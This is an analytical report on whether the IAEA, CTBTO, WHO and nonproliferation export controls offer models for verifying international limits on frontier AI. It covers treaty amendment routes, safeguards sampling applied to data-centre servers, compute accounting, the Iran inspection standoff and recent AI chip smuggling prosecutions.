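The IAEA has often taken on work that its founders did not foresee. In *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?*, Hibbs (2017), a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, attributes much of this to disasters. After Chernobyl, governments agreed on three new nuclear safety conventions, and the agency's safety work grew quickly because the scale of the accident had left the Soviet Union with little power to resist. The agency's statute does not mention nuclear security, which means protecting material and plants from thieves and terrorists, but the agency offers countries review missions, training, databases and standards for it. This work expanded after smugglers began trafficking nuclear material from the former Soviet Union, and again after the attacks of September 2001.

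Governments accepted the IAEA's help but kept control. The agency has wanted binding safety standards since the 1960s, but its Board has never agreed to them. Although the main safety convention made the agency its secretariat, it gave the agency no power to write rules or check compliance. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the agency's staff proposed that countries formally commit to hosting safety reviews, but powerful states defeated the proposal. Many developing countries also resisted the growth of the agency's security work. The September 11 attacks in 2001 prompted an amendment to the convention on protecting nuclear material, which took effect only in 2016.

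A serious AI accident might similarly persuade governments to let the IAEA offer advice, training and voluntary reviews, which could be useful. Hibbs notes that countries that sell reactors now urge their customers to host IAEA reviews, and that a government that refuses one may lead its public to suspect it is hiding something. But reviewing chatbots would take the IAEA much further from its statute than nuclear security does. Voluntary reviews also depend on the goodwill of the country under review, and the countries that most need checking are the least likely to cooperate.

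Opposition would also come from countries without large AI companies. Most members joined the IAEA for its help with nuclear technology, and soon after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect they agreed to let money for that help grow alongside money for safeguards. In 2017, Hibbs put annual funding at €90 million for that help and €135 million for safeguards. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained in July about the agency's "hyperfocus on safeguards", which it said takes most of the regular budget. Iran has its own reasons to dislike inspectors, but countries that never expect to train a large AI model could fairly ask what they would gain from paying for AI inspections. Belfield's proposal to offer access to chips in exchange for accepting checks would help here.

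The IAEA has staff who would be useful in governing AI. Its inspectors are used to entering sensitive sites, and its lawyers have long experience negotiating access with governments. Its statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or take instructions from any government, and AI companies would want both protections from any inspectorate. But few of the agency's staff were hired to understand how a company trains a large model, so it would have to recruit from the same small pool as everyone else.

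The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, shows little interest in taking on AI. He doubts that anyone can govern it worldwide. In Dialogue Earth's *If you are in the business of peace, you must talk*, he called himself an "AI optimist" and rejected "AI catastrophism", although he worries about weapons that operate with no human in the loop. The agency's members would decide whether to enlarge its mandate, but they would probably hesitate to give it a large new task that its head was not asking for.

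### The CTBTO

The nuclear test ban treaty is even narrower than the IAEA's statute and would be harder to amend. Its amendment procedure does not operate until the treaty is in force. An amendment will then need a majority of members in favour and none against, so any one member could block a role in AI.

The CTBTO can work without a treaty in force because it is formally a Preparatory Commission, set up to get everything ready for the day the treaty takes effect. The countries that had signed the treaty created the commission by resolution eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and gave it its own legal standing, staff and budget. Building the detection stations, running them and sending their data to members all count as preparation, because an untested network would not be ready. The network detected each of the six nuclear tests that North Korea announced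 between 2006 and 2017. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, because a country's duty to admit inspectors comes from the treaty itself.

The CTBTO has gone beyond its original purpose once, to help tsunami warning centres. Its stations were already collecting the data, and no government had anything to lose from a faster warning. Monitoring AI would be a much bigger change. The sensors would be useless because a training run makes no shock wave. Some of the staff might be useful, though, because they know how to bring data from stations in about 90 countries to one centre in Vienna and show that no host government has altered it on the way. Monitors of data centres would face the same problem.

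Nobody prominent seems to have proposed giving the CTBTO itself a role in AI. Doing so would be risky for the test ban, since an unrelated new task would give countries that have not ratified the treaty another reason to stay out.

The CTBTO is more useful as an example of how to begin. Governments that signed an AI agreement could create a preparatory commission the same week. While parliaments debated ratification, its staff could compile a register of large data centres from information governments volunteered, and hold trial inspections where both the company and its government agreed. The OPCW began as a preparatory commission, which worked from 1993 until the chemical weapons ban took effect in 1997. But the CTBTO has been provisional for thirty years, and an AI commission could get stuck in the same way, with skilled staff but no right to enter the buildings that worried people most.

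### The WHO and the 1996 ruling

The WHO's constitution says its objective is the highest possible level of health for all peoples. That sounds broad enough to cover anything that might kill many of them. The WHO's members, meeting as the World Health Assembly, tested how broad it was in 1993 by asking the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment.

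In July 1996 the Court declined to answer, by eleven votes to three. A UN agency may ask the Court only about legal questions that arise within the scope of its own activities. The judges accepted that the WHO could study what nuclear weapons do to people and help doctors prepare for the victims. But a bomb does the same damage to health whether or not its use is legal, so they held that legality was outside the WHO's work. They also reasoned that an international organisation has only the powers its members gave it and any others it needs to do its job, and that questions about armaments belong to the UN itself. On the same day they answered a similar question from the UN General Assembly.

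By this reasoning the WHO could study how AI affects health, set standards for software that reads X-rays and respond to an epidemic started with an AI model's help, but it could not license frontier models on the ground that one might someday help to start an epidemic. The ruling was only advisory, and the IAEA's security work suggests that an organisation can go beyond its founding text if its members let it, but some member would almost certainly object if an organisation tried this with frontier AI.

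Amending the WHO's constitution would take a two-thirds vote of the World Health Assembly and then acceptance by two-thirds of the members, or about 130 countries. The process is much like the IAEA's and could be just as slow. But the WHO can also make binding rules within its existing mandate, and South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries, contrasts two ways of doing so. Under Article 21, the Assembly can adopt regulations, which bind every member that does not opt out by a deadline. Under Article 19, it can adopt agreements, which bind only the countries that ratify them.

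The International Health Regulations belong to the first kind. The Assembly amended them in June 2024, adding, among other changes, a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency". Governments had until 19 July 2025 to reject the changes, which took effect two months later, according to the WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). Eleven of the 196 countries in the system rejected them, the Ugandan newspaper New Vision reported, and the United States was one of the eleven. The changes bound the other 185 countries within fifteen months of being adopted.

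The main difference from the IAEA is that the WHO treats a government's silence as consent rather than refusal. Article 21 of the WHO constitution covers only a few health subjects, such as stopping the spread of disease and the safety of medicines, so it would not help with frontier AI. But the drafters of an AI treaty could copy the rule that silence counts as consent. It would suit technical details that go out of date quickly, such as the computing power above which a training run needs inspection.

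An opt-out also lets a country escape the rules by objecting in time. Health regulations are still worth having if eleven countries stay out, but a limit on training runs would achieve very little if the United States or China opted out.

### The Pandemic Agreement

The WHO's slower procedure is the better guide to how an AI treaty might go. Governments began negotiating the Pandemic Agreement in early 2022, with the memory of COVID-19 still fresh. In May 2025 a committee of the World Health Assembly approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*, and the full Assembly adopted it the next day. No country has signed it, because the Assembly must first adopt an annex on sharing pathogens, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025). Sixty countries must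 then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

Under the annex, countries where a dangerous new virus appears would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return would get a fair share of the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies make from them. Negotiators were supposed to finish by May 2026, but that month the Assembly gave them another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes two rival plans under discussion in July, one from African countries and one from the European Union. Both include a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO and legally binding contracts. They differ on where the samples and data should be kept, the terms for passing them on, and when a company starts to owe something in return. Negotiators also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, leaving the WHO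 to work out the rest with each manufacturer.

The latest round ended on 13 November. The Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes reported considerable progress on both halves of the trade, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Governments now aim to finish the annex in time for the Assembly in May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If they succeed, the agreement will have taken more than five years to open for signature.

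The WHO's pandemic agreement talks had advantages that AI talks would lack. The WHO already had the mandate, the negotiators and a venue, and COVID-19, which prompted the agreement, had recently killed millions of people. The United States, the most prominent sceptic, had announced before the vote that it was leaving the organisation. Disagreement over who gets the benefits held up the agreement, and any AI agreement that offers chips or models in return for inspections will have to settle the same question.

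### What governments and others have proposed

Most proposals to use existing institutions for AI would not give the main role to any of these three. Afina and Lewis thought an AI agency could be new or could grow out of a body such as the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and telecoms standards. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an article in a Yale journal, argues against a single AI agency because its subject would be too wide and the UN's members are too divided. It proposes that each UN agency start AI work in its own field instead. The WHO would handle medical AI and the IAEA would handle AI in reactors, which both can largely do already. No agency would be responsible for a general-purpose model that escapes its developer's control, because that risk falls outside all of their fields.

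Governments and UN officials have mostly talked about creating a new body. In 2023 António Guterres backed an AI watchdog that would act like the IAEA, according to RSIS. In July 2025 China became the first major power to formally propose a world organisation for AI, according to a Völkerrechtsblog post that argues for its own version. American opposition rules out both a new inspectorate and a bigger IAEA. Some campaigners have turned to national law, which requires no international body. After the UN meetings in September, Aguirre asked every country to license AI companies and bar those that fail basic safety requirements from its market.

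The General Assembly set up the UN's new scientific panel and Global Dialogue by resolution, which avoided all the amendment rules. The panel issued a preliminary report within eleven months, which was quick because no government had to give anything up. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) says the new mechanisms do not aim to enforce a universal approach.

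### The quickest route

| Legal step | Example | Time taken | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend a founding treaty | IAEA Board, 1999 | 27 years so far | Nothing yet |
| Negotiate a new agreement in an existing body | Pandemic Agreement | Nearly five years so far | A text that nobody can sign yet |
| Adopt rules with an opt-out | Health regulations, 2024 | 15 months | Binding rules for 185 countries |
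| Pass a UN resolution | Scientific panel on AI | 11 months to a first report | Advice |
| Create a preparatory commission | CTBTO | Eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature | Staff and a network, but no inspections |

The last row excludes the more than two years spent negotiating the test ban treaty. The opt-out row also makes that method look faster than it is, because the health regulations already existed and the talks on amending them had taken about two years.

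Secondment, which means lending an employee to another organisation for a fixed period, usually with a job to come back to, is faster than anything in the table. The employee and both employers have to agree, but no parliament has to vote. UN organisations already have a standard agreement for lending staff to each other, and the IAEA's statute allows its Board to make agreements with bodies whose work is related to its own. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggested that a UN assessment of AI risks and an independent scientific one could share advisers, experts or staff, which would give the UN assessment more technical depth and the scientific one more political influence. It also warned that too close a connection could slow the scientists down. An IAEA inspector could join a national AI safety institute on similar terms within months.

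Borrowing staff from the IAEA or the CTBTO may not be necessary. Both organizations normally limit professional staff to about seven years, so experienced people leave every year and anyone can hire them. Inspectors who move keep their skills and contacts but lose their legal right to enter a site, so secondment cannot replace an agreement on inspections, though it can help in drafting a better one. Secondment also leaves the lending organization with fewer inspectors for its own work, such as checking reactors.

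Copying is the next quickest route if governments start with a resolution or a preparatory commission and add inspection powers later. Extension by amendment is the slowest. Extension would become attractive mainly if the United States and China agreed on limits for AI and wanted checks to begin at once. They could then ask the IAEA to lend inspectors and procedures to a new body next door, without waiting for 122 governments to accept an amendment.

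## Does nuclear verification help check limits on AI?

Several of the IAEA's inspection methods, though designed for uranium, would work on computers with little change. If the agency lent inspectors to check an AI agreement between the United States and China, they could probably establish that declared chips are where their owner says they are. Nuclear experience would help less with working out what the chips are doing, which is much harder.

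### How safeguards work

A country under safeguards begins by declaring its nuclear material: how much it has, in what form and in which building. It also sends the agency the design of each plant, so that inspectors know where material could enter and leave. Each plant then keeps accounts, much as a warehouse does:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

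Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 150. It should have 1,050 left. If its staff measure only 1,048, two kilograms are unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken them, but uranium also sticks to the inside of pipes, and no scale is perfect. The agency's analysts therefore work out whether measurement error could explain the gap.

Inspectors test the plant's figures by measuring a sample of items themselves. Each sampled item then has what *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (2016) calls paired measurements, one from the plant and one from the inspector. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, the inspectors look for the cause, according to *The effectiveness of sampling plans*. Before they leave, they put seals on containers and set up cameras. As long as the seals stay intact and the cameras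 keep running, the agency has what it calls continuity of knowledge and doesn't have to measure everything again on the next visit.

In Vienna, analysts compare the declarations and the inspectors' results with satellite images, scientific papers, trade records and information from other governments. A country could account for all the nuclear material in its declared plants and still have a secret plant. The comparison might expose it, for example if the country had imported far more equipment than its declared plants could use. The Additional Protocol, which the agency developed after its failure in Iraq, gives the analysts more information to compare.

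The standard safeguards agreement calls for "timely detection" if a country diverts "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but does not define either term. An advisory group of technical experts spent several years quantifying them, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a country could make one bomb, allowing for losses during production. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium. The target time for detection depends on how quickly a country could turn the material into a weapon. It is about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and a year for the low-enriched uranium in ordinary reactor fuel.

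These targets are hard to meet at large plants. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent comes to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Chips are easier to account for, because they can be counted one by one, can carry serial numbers and don't get stuck in pipes as plutonium can.

### Twenty-four tools

Most arguments about an "IAEA for AI" compare whole institutions. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) instead looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 of the tools the agency uses to evaluate countries. Krawec judged the counterparts on their technical complexity, whether one party could set them up alone, who would be willing to do so, and whether the work would take a year or decades.

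An open-source database was judged highly feasible. The IAEA's version searches the web for keywords about nuclear technology and collects news reports, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts. It refreshes twice a day and tags each item by country and facility. Analysts then correct the tags and discard irrelevant items, which takes each of them between five minutes and an hour a day. A version for AI could track model releases, patents and chip shipments. Since everything in it would already be public, a small research group could build one without permission from any government or company.

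Krawec gave voluntary reporting a medium rating. Countries can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for instance by reporting exports of uranium ore concentrate or sending updates monthly instead of yearly. AI companies do something similar when they publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Krawec would like them to add incidents, known cases of misuse and detailed results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. But a company can stop reporting whenever it likes. Even so, Fujimoto and Benz think this may be the right aim for military AI at present. They suggest it may be too early for arms control, and that governments could begin with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without imposing limits.

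A hardware inventory got a low rating. Nuclear plants must give the IAEA an itemised list of their material, and a data centre could file a similar list of its chips, servers, and networking and cooling equipment. The list would stay confidential, as declarations to the IAEA do. Krawec objects that no international body has the power to demand it.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement of how easily somebody could adopt each tool, not how much cheating it would catch. A company could break a limit on training without leaving a trace in an open-source database. The hardware inventory would probably catch the most cheating, because it gives inspectors something definite to check. The obstacle to it is political. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately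 if governments let them in.

Krawec also argues that the IAEA's system works because its sources of information overlap. Overlapping sources would help verify limits on AI too. If a company declared 10,000 servers but satellite thermal images suggested the building was using enough power for 20,000, inspectors would know where to go next. As a first step that would not need a treaty, Krawec suggests a research programme on verification, perhaps within the OECD's Global Partnership on AI.

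### Counting servers

Inspectors cannot open every server in a large data centre, and they do not need to. Suppose a company declares 10,000 servers but has secretly moved some of them elsewhere. The IAEA's standard sampling formula gives the number to check:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of servers declared, d is the number missing, and n is the number that inspectors check. β is the chance that inspectors miss the diversion because none of the missing servers is in their sample.

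If inspectors choose n servers at random, the chance that a particular missing server is left out of the sample is 1 − n/N. The chance that all d missing servers are left out is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. The formula is approximate, but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the exact method never saves more than three checks in any case that matters for safeguards.

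With a 5 per cent chance of missing the diversion, β is 0.05, and the results are:

| Servers missing out of 10,000 | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 500 | 60 |
| 50 | 582 |
| 5 | 4,508 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Inspectors can find a large diversion with very little work, but to be fairly sure of finding one missing server, they would have to check nearly all of them. The number of checks needed depends mostly on the share of servers that is missing. If a company declared a million servers and 50,000 were gone, about 60 checks would still be enough.

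To use the formula, inspectors first have to decide how big a diversion they need to catch. For nuclear material, they base this on the significant quantity. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* assumes the cheat empties as few containers as possible. If each container holds half a kilogram of uranium-235, the cheat has to empty 50 of them to get 25 kilograms, so d is 50.

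Nobody has agreed on a significant quantity of compute, but one can be calculated for a given treaty. Suppose the treaty bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and that an AI chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. One chip then does about 1.3 × 10^22 operations a year, so a banned run would take about 8,000 chips, or 1,000 eight-chip servers, running for a year. A cheat who took 500 servers would need two years, and one who took 50 would need twenty. Under this treaty, inspectors who made 60 random checks every year would have a good chance of catching anyone who took enough servers from this data centre to matter.

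The amount of plutonium in a bomb has not changed much since 1945, but the compute needed for a given level of AI falls as algorithms improve. If developers could get the same result with a tenth of the operations, the treaty's limit would have to fall to 10^25 operations. Fifty missing servers could then reach it in two years, and inspectors would need 582 checks instead of 60. An AI agency would therefore have to revise its significant quantity regularly.

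Anyone can use the formula, but experienced inspectors also know how people cheat. A country can move material from one plant to another just ahead of the inspectors, so that they count it twice. The IAEA counters this by inspecting several plants at the same time. A company could use the same trick with a few lorries of servers. It could also leave the right number of servers on the racks with old chips inside, so inspectors have to test the chips as well as check the serial numbers.

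### What a count leaves out

Even a perfect count covers only the servers that a company or government has declared, and rivals making an agreement would worry about undeclared data centres. Scher and Thiergart would track where each chip goes, starting at the few factories that make chips, rather than rely on finding those data centres. They prefer this partly because developers are getting better at spreading a training run over several sites. If a government could combine many data centres of about 5,000 chips each, inspectors would have to watch fairly small buildings as well as enormous ones.

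Counting chips also doesn't show how they are used. A data centre can switch from answering customers' questions to a forbidden training run without moving any servers. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, which is similar to the accounting at a nuclear plant but uses chip-hours instead of kilograms. The operator logs everything the chips do, and a verifier re-runs parts of the declared work to check that the log is accurate. If the accurate entries account for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few remain for a violation.

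The larger the site, the larger the share of its computing the verifier has to confirm. The 10,000 servers in the example hold 80,000 chips, which provide about 700 million chip-hours a year. The banned run needs about 70 million, so the verifier would have to confirm honest use for more than 90 per cent of the total, which is a demanding standard. The re-running also has to happen in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, and none exists yet.

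A less intrusive option is to infer what the chips are doing from their power consumption, but Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult if a well-resourced government were trying to disguise the activity. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors might allow groups of 128 chips to exchange data quickly within the group but only very slowly outside it. The outside connection would be fast enough to send text answers to customers but too slow for the constant data exchange that a large training run needs. This would take only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

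Counting servers would also not reveal whether someone had stolen a copy of a model. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors who arrived after a theft could not undo it, so the best remedy is to stop the weights from leaving. Slow outside connections would help here too, since a terabyte would take about three months to send at one megabit a second.

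*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines these problems in much more detail than Mauricio Baker's optimistic 2023 study of nuclear arms control. It draws on 18 interviews with experts and describes six layers of verification for rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. Three depend on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people, and consist of whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. A complete version of any one layer could in principle verify an agreement, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

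Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the hardware layers until researchers solve many problems, and many of the devices do not exist yet. The layers that depend on people are nearly ready, but it is unclear how well they would work, since a government can choose loyal staff and limit how many people know a secret. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could expose trade secrets or concentrate power in whoever runs it. Scher and Thiergart also think most of the technology needs years of research, but they add that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access.

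Nuclear laboratories have worked on one of the hardest of these problems, which is how to check something without seeing it. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment to measure material from nuclear warheads. The measurements would have revealed how the warhead worked, so the equipment showed inspectors only whether the object had passed. Each side also had to be sure that the other had not tampered with the equipment. A device that taps the data between AI chips would raise the same two difficulties. The three parties never used the equipment, but engineers who worked on it could save an AI project a good deal of time.

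### When a government refuses

The IAEA cannot punish a country that breaks the rules. Its board can report the country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The OPCW depends on the Council in much the same way. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, looks at three countries where this dependence mattered.

In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's membership rights because it had used chemical weapons. Russia protected Syria from stronger measures in the UN Security Council, where Russia is a permanent member. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia had lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council, and the United States imposed sanctions, but by that November the OPCW had not opened an official investigation.

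Syria's government fell in December 2024, and its successors let OPCW experts in within months. The experts could start quickly because they had spent a decade recording what the old government had failed to explain. Inspectors who cannot enforce anything may still be valuable if they are ready when the political situation changes.

The Iran case is the longest of the three and the most relevant to AI. After the IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council imposed sanctions, which led to negotiations and then to the nuclear deal of 2015. Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, and the deal gradually fell apart.

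In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Brundage, writing during the bombing, observed that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran. Inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran had enriched, but not whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon, which the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about. Brundage expects similar gaps with AI. Inspectors may be able to track the ten largest data centres, but they will find it much harder to discover that a company has switched off a safety feature because it was slowing research.

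Brundage thinks the crisis might not have happened if the 2015 deal had still been in force, so the strikes do not show that the inspections were useless. Under the deal, governments had agreed in advance what Iran could do, and the inspectors could tell them whether it was complying. By 2025 the inspectors' findings were still credible, but the two sides no longer had the reason the deal had given them to act on those findings peacefully.

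Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the attacks of June 2025. On 12 June it had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency's latest estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025. At 60 per cent enrichment, that much uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and the agency aims to detect the loss of even one within about a month.

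Diplomacy has not restored access. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, and that war ended in June with an interim agreement. Inspections were a key part of the agreement, and the IAEA's director general signalled that his staff would visit the enrichment sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026). The inspectors have not been able to visit them. In September the agency's board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, so the Council is unlikely to act, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The inspectors' evidence was at least as clear as in 2006, when the Council did act, but the great powers no longer agreed on how to respond.

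Iran says the strikes made safe access impossible and that it cannot discuss monitoring while it is under military threat. At an IAEA meeting in November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that there was no technical obstacle. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. A week before the meeting, President Trump had said the United States did not need a deal. The bombed sites were still closed at the start of December.

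The IAEA still has some information about Iran's nuclear sites. In its November report, it noted regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran probably keeps much of its enriched uranium, according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Inspectors can use such information to decide where to look, but not to determine how much uranium is inside. According to Arms Control Association's *Beyond Access* (2026), safeguards are really tested when inspectors cannot reach a site, equipment stops sending data or required records no longer arrive. Iran has now tested the IAEA's safeguards in this way for a year and a half.

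An AI agency could face the same test with fewer options. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, both have vetoes in the Security Council, so an agency that depended on the Council could do nothing about a violation by either. An agreement could partly make up for this by treating refusing access as a violation in itself, as Baker and colleagues suggest. Nobody would then have to prove what was happening at the site, but governments would still have to decide how to respond. Wasil takes some comfort that an AI agreement need not be permanent, since ten or thirty years might give researchers time to learn how to build advanced AI safely.

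Verification depends on governments having time to react when somebody cheats. The 2015 deal kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which left time to negotiate after a violation. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or even seconds, though others could take months. Annual visits would not catch the quick changes in time. Monitoring equipment would have to run continuously, and a government that wanted to cheat could disconnect it, as Iran did in 2022 when it removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras.

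## Do nonproliferation export controls work for AI chips?

A government can turn inspectors away, as Iran has, but it cannot train a large AI model without chips, and the countries that control the supply can refuse to sell them. The United States has done this since October 2022, using laws, officials and methods that it and its allies put in place largely to keep weapons technology from spreading. Governments have applied export controls to AI on a larger scale than any other part of nonproliferation, so there are results to examine as well as predictions.

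### Four groups of suppliers

Four export control regimes cover most of what a weapons programme would want to buy abroad.

| Regime | Since | Members | Goods | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 | Nuclear material and equipment | Member | Member |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 43 | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | Outside | Outside |
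| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 | Missiles, large drones and their parts | Member | Outside |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods, including computers and chips | Member | Outside |

Each regime's control list uses technical thresholds to separate sensitive goods from ordinary ones. Before granting a licence, a government asks who the buyer is and what the goods are for. It may also send an official to inspect the goods after delivery. Most members also have catch-all rules, which require a licence even for unlisted goods if the exporter knows they are going to a weapons programme. Many governments adopted these rules after 1991, when it emerged that Iraq's weapons engineers had bought much of their equipment legally.

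Members that learn of a refusal also promise not to undercut it. Suppose Germany refuses to sell a machine tool to a company it suspects of making centrifuges. Japan, a fellow member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, is then supposed to consult Germany before selling that company the same tool. Wassenaar's version is weaker, because a member that approves a sale another member has refused only has to report it afterwards.

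The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, a Cold War committee in which the United States and its allies could veto each other's sales to the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar admitted Russia and takes every decision by consensus, so Russia can block any change to the list of controlled goods. It has blocked many since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member. The existing list still works for older goods, but chips improve so quickly that without regular updates it soon misses the most important ones.

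Removing Russia would still leave gaps in the regimes' membership. Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, belongs to none of the four regimes. Neither do Malaysia and Singapore, which smugglers have used as transit points.

The United States has mostly worked around Wassenaar. In 2023 it persuaded Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential chipmaking machines, to restrict exports. The next year it began waiving some of its licence requirements for countries with equivalent national rules, including Britain, France and Canada. These arrangements resemble CoCom more than Wassenaar because the participating countries mostly agree on whom they are worried about.

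### One server, from order to inspection

Suppose a company in Malaysia orders a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips from an American manufacturer. The manufacturer first has to classify it. Holland & Knight (2026) give the entries on the American control list as 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The main test is a score:

score = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

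An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives it a score of roughly 15,800, and chips that score 4,800 or more are on the export control list. The score is hard to fake, but a company can design a chip that scores just below the threshold. The original 2022 rule covered only chips that also had a fast connection to other chips, and Nvidia soon offered China a version of an older chip with a slower connection.

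Next the manufacturer checks the buyer. It compares names with government blacklists, asks what the servers are for and looks for warning signs, such as a large order from a company with no data centre. The obvious way to evade these checks is to buy through a front company. In November 2025 the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people in a Florida case. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the supposed buyer was Janford Realtor, a firm that prosecutors say had never completed a property deal.

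If a chip sale needs an export licence, the manufacturer applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments can also review the application. But until November 2026 most sales to Malaysia needed no licence, so no official had to review them beforehand. In a Los Angeles case, the paperwork named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and appeared valid when the goods left the United States.

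Intermediaries can also divert servers in transit. The largest American case concerns Super Micro, a server manufacturer that faces no charges. In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the Justice Department alleges that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the end user, and that a logistics firm then repacked many of them in unmarked boxes for China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there in a few weeks of spring 2025.

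The last safeguard is a visit after delivery. In August 2025, Super Micro's own compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's warehouse. Prosecutors say that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China. That December, on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras filmed a broker and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto replicas. The broker pleaded guilty in November 2026. A Super Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and a third defendant is at large.

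Switching the servers on would have exposed the replicas, and an experienced nuclear inspector would probably have insisted on a test like that. But BIS has few people to send. In 2024 it had fewer than 600 employees to handle all controlled exports, and only one officer abroad to cover Southeast Asia and Australia. That officer might check centrifuge parts one week and AI servers the next, so paying for a second one would help with both nuclear weapons and AI. Few other items in a nonproliferation budget would help with AI so directly.

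Nobody has published a reliable total for smuggled chips. Besides the American cases, prosecutors in Taiwan allege that 74 of 130 advanced servers in one scheme reached China, and a Chinese national faces charges over 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. A Gigabyte server with banned Nvidia chips was found in Shanghai after the company had shipped it to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

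Smugglers also evaded nuclear export controls. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan sold centrifuge technology to Libya, including parts made in Malaysia and shipped through Dubai. Western governments seized a shipment in October 2003, nearly thirty years after the Nuclear Suppliers Group was founded. The following year the UN Security Council required every country to control exports that could help build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but no such requirement covers AI chips.

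### Four years of changing rules

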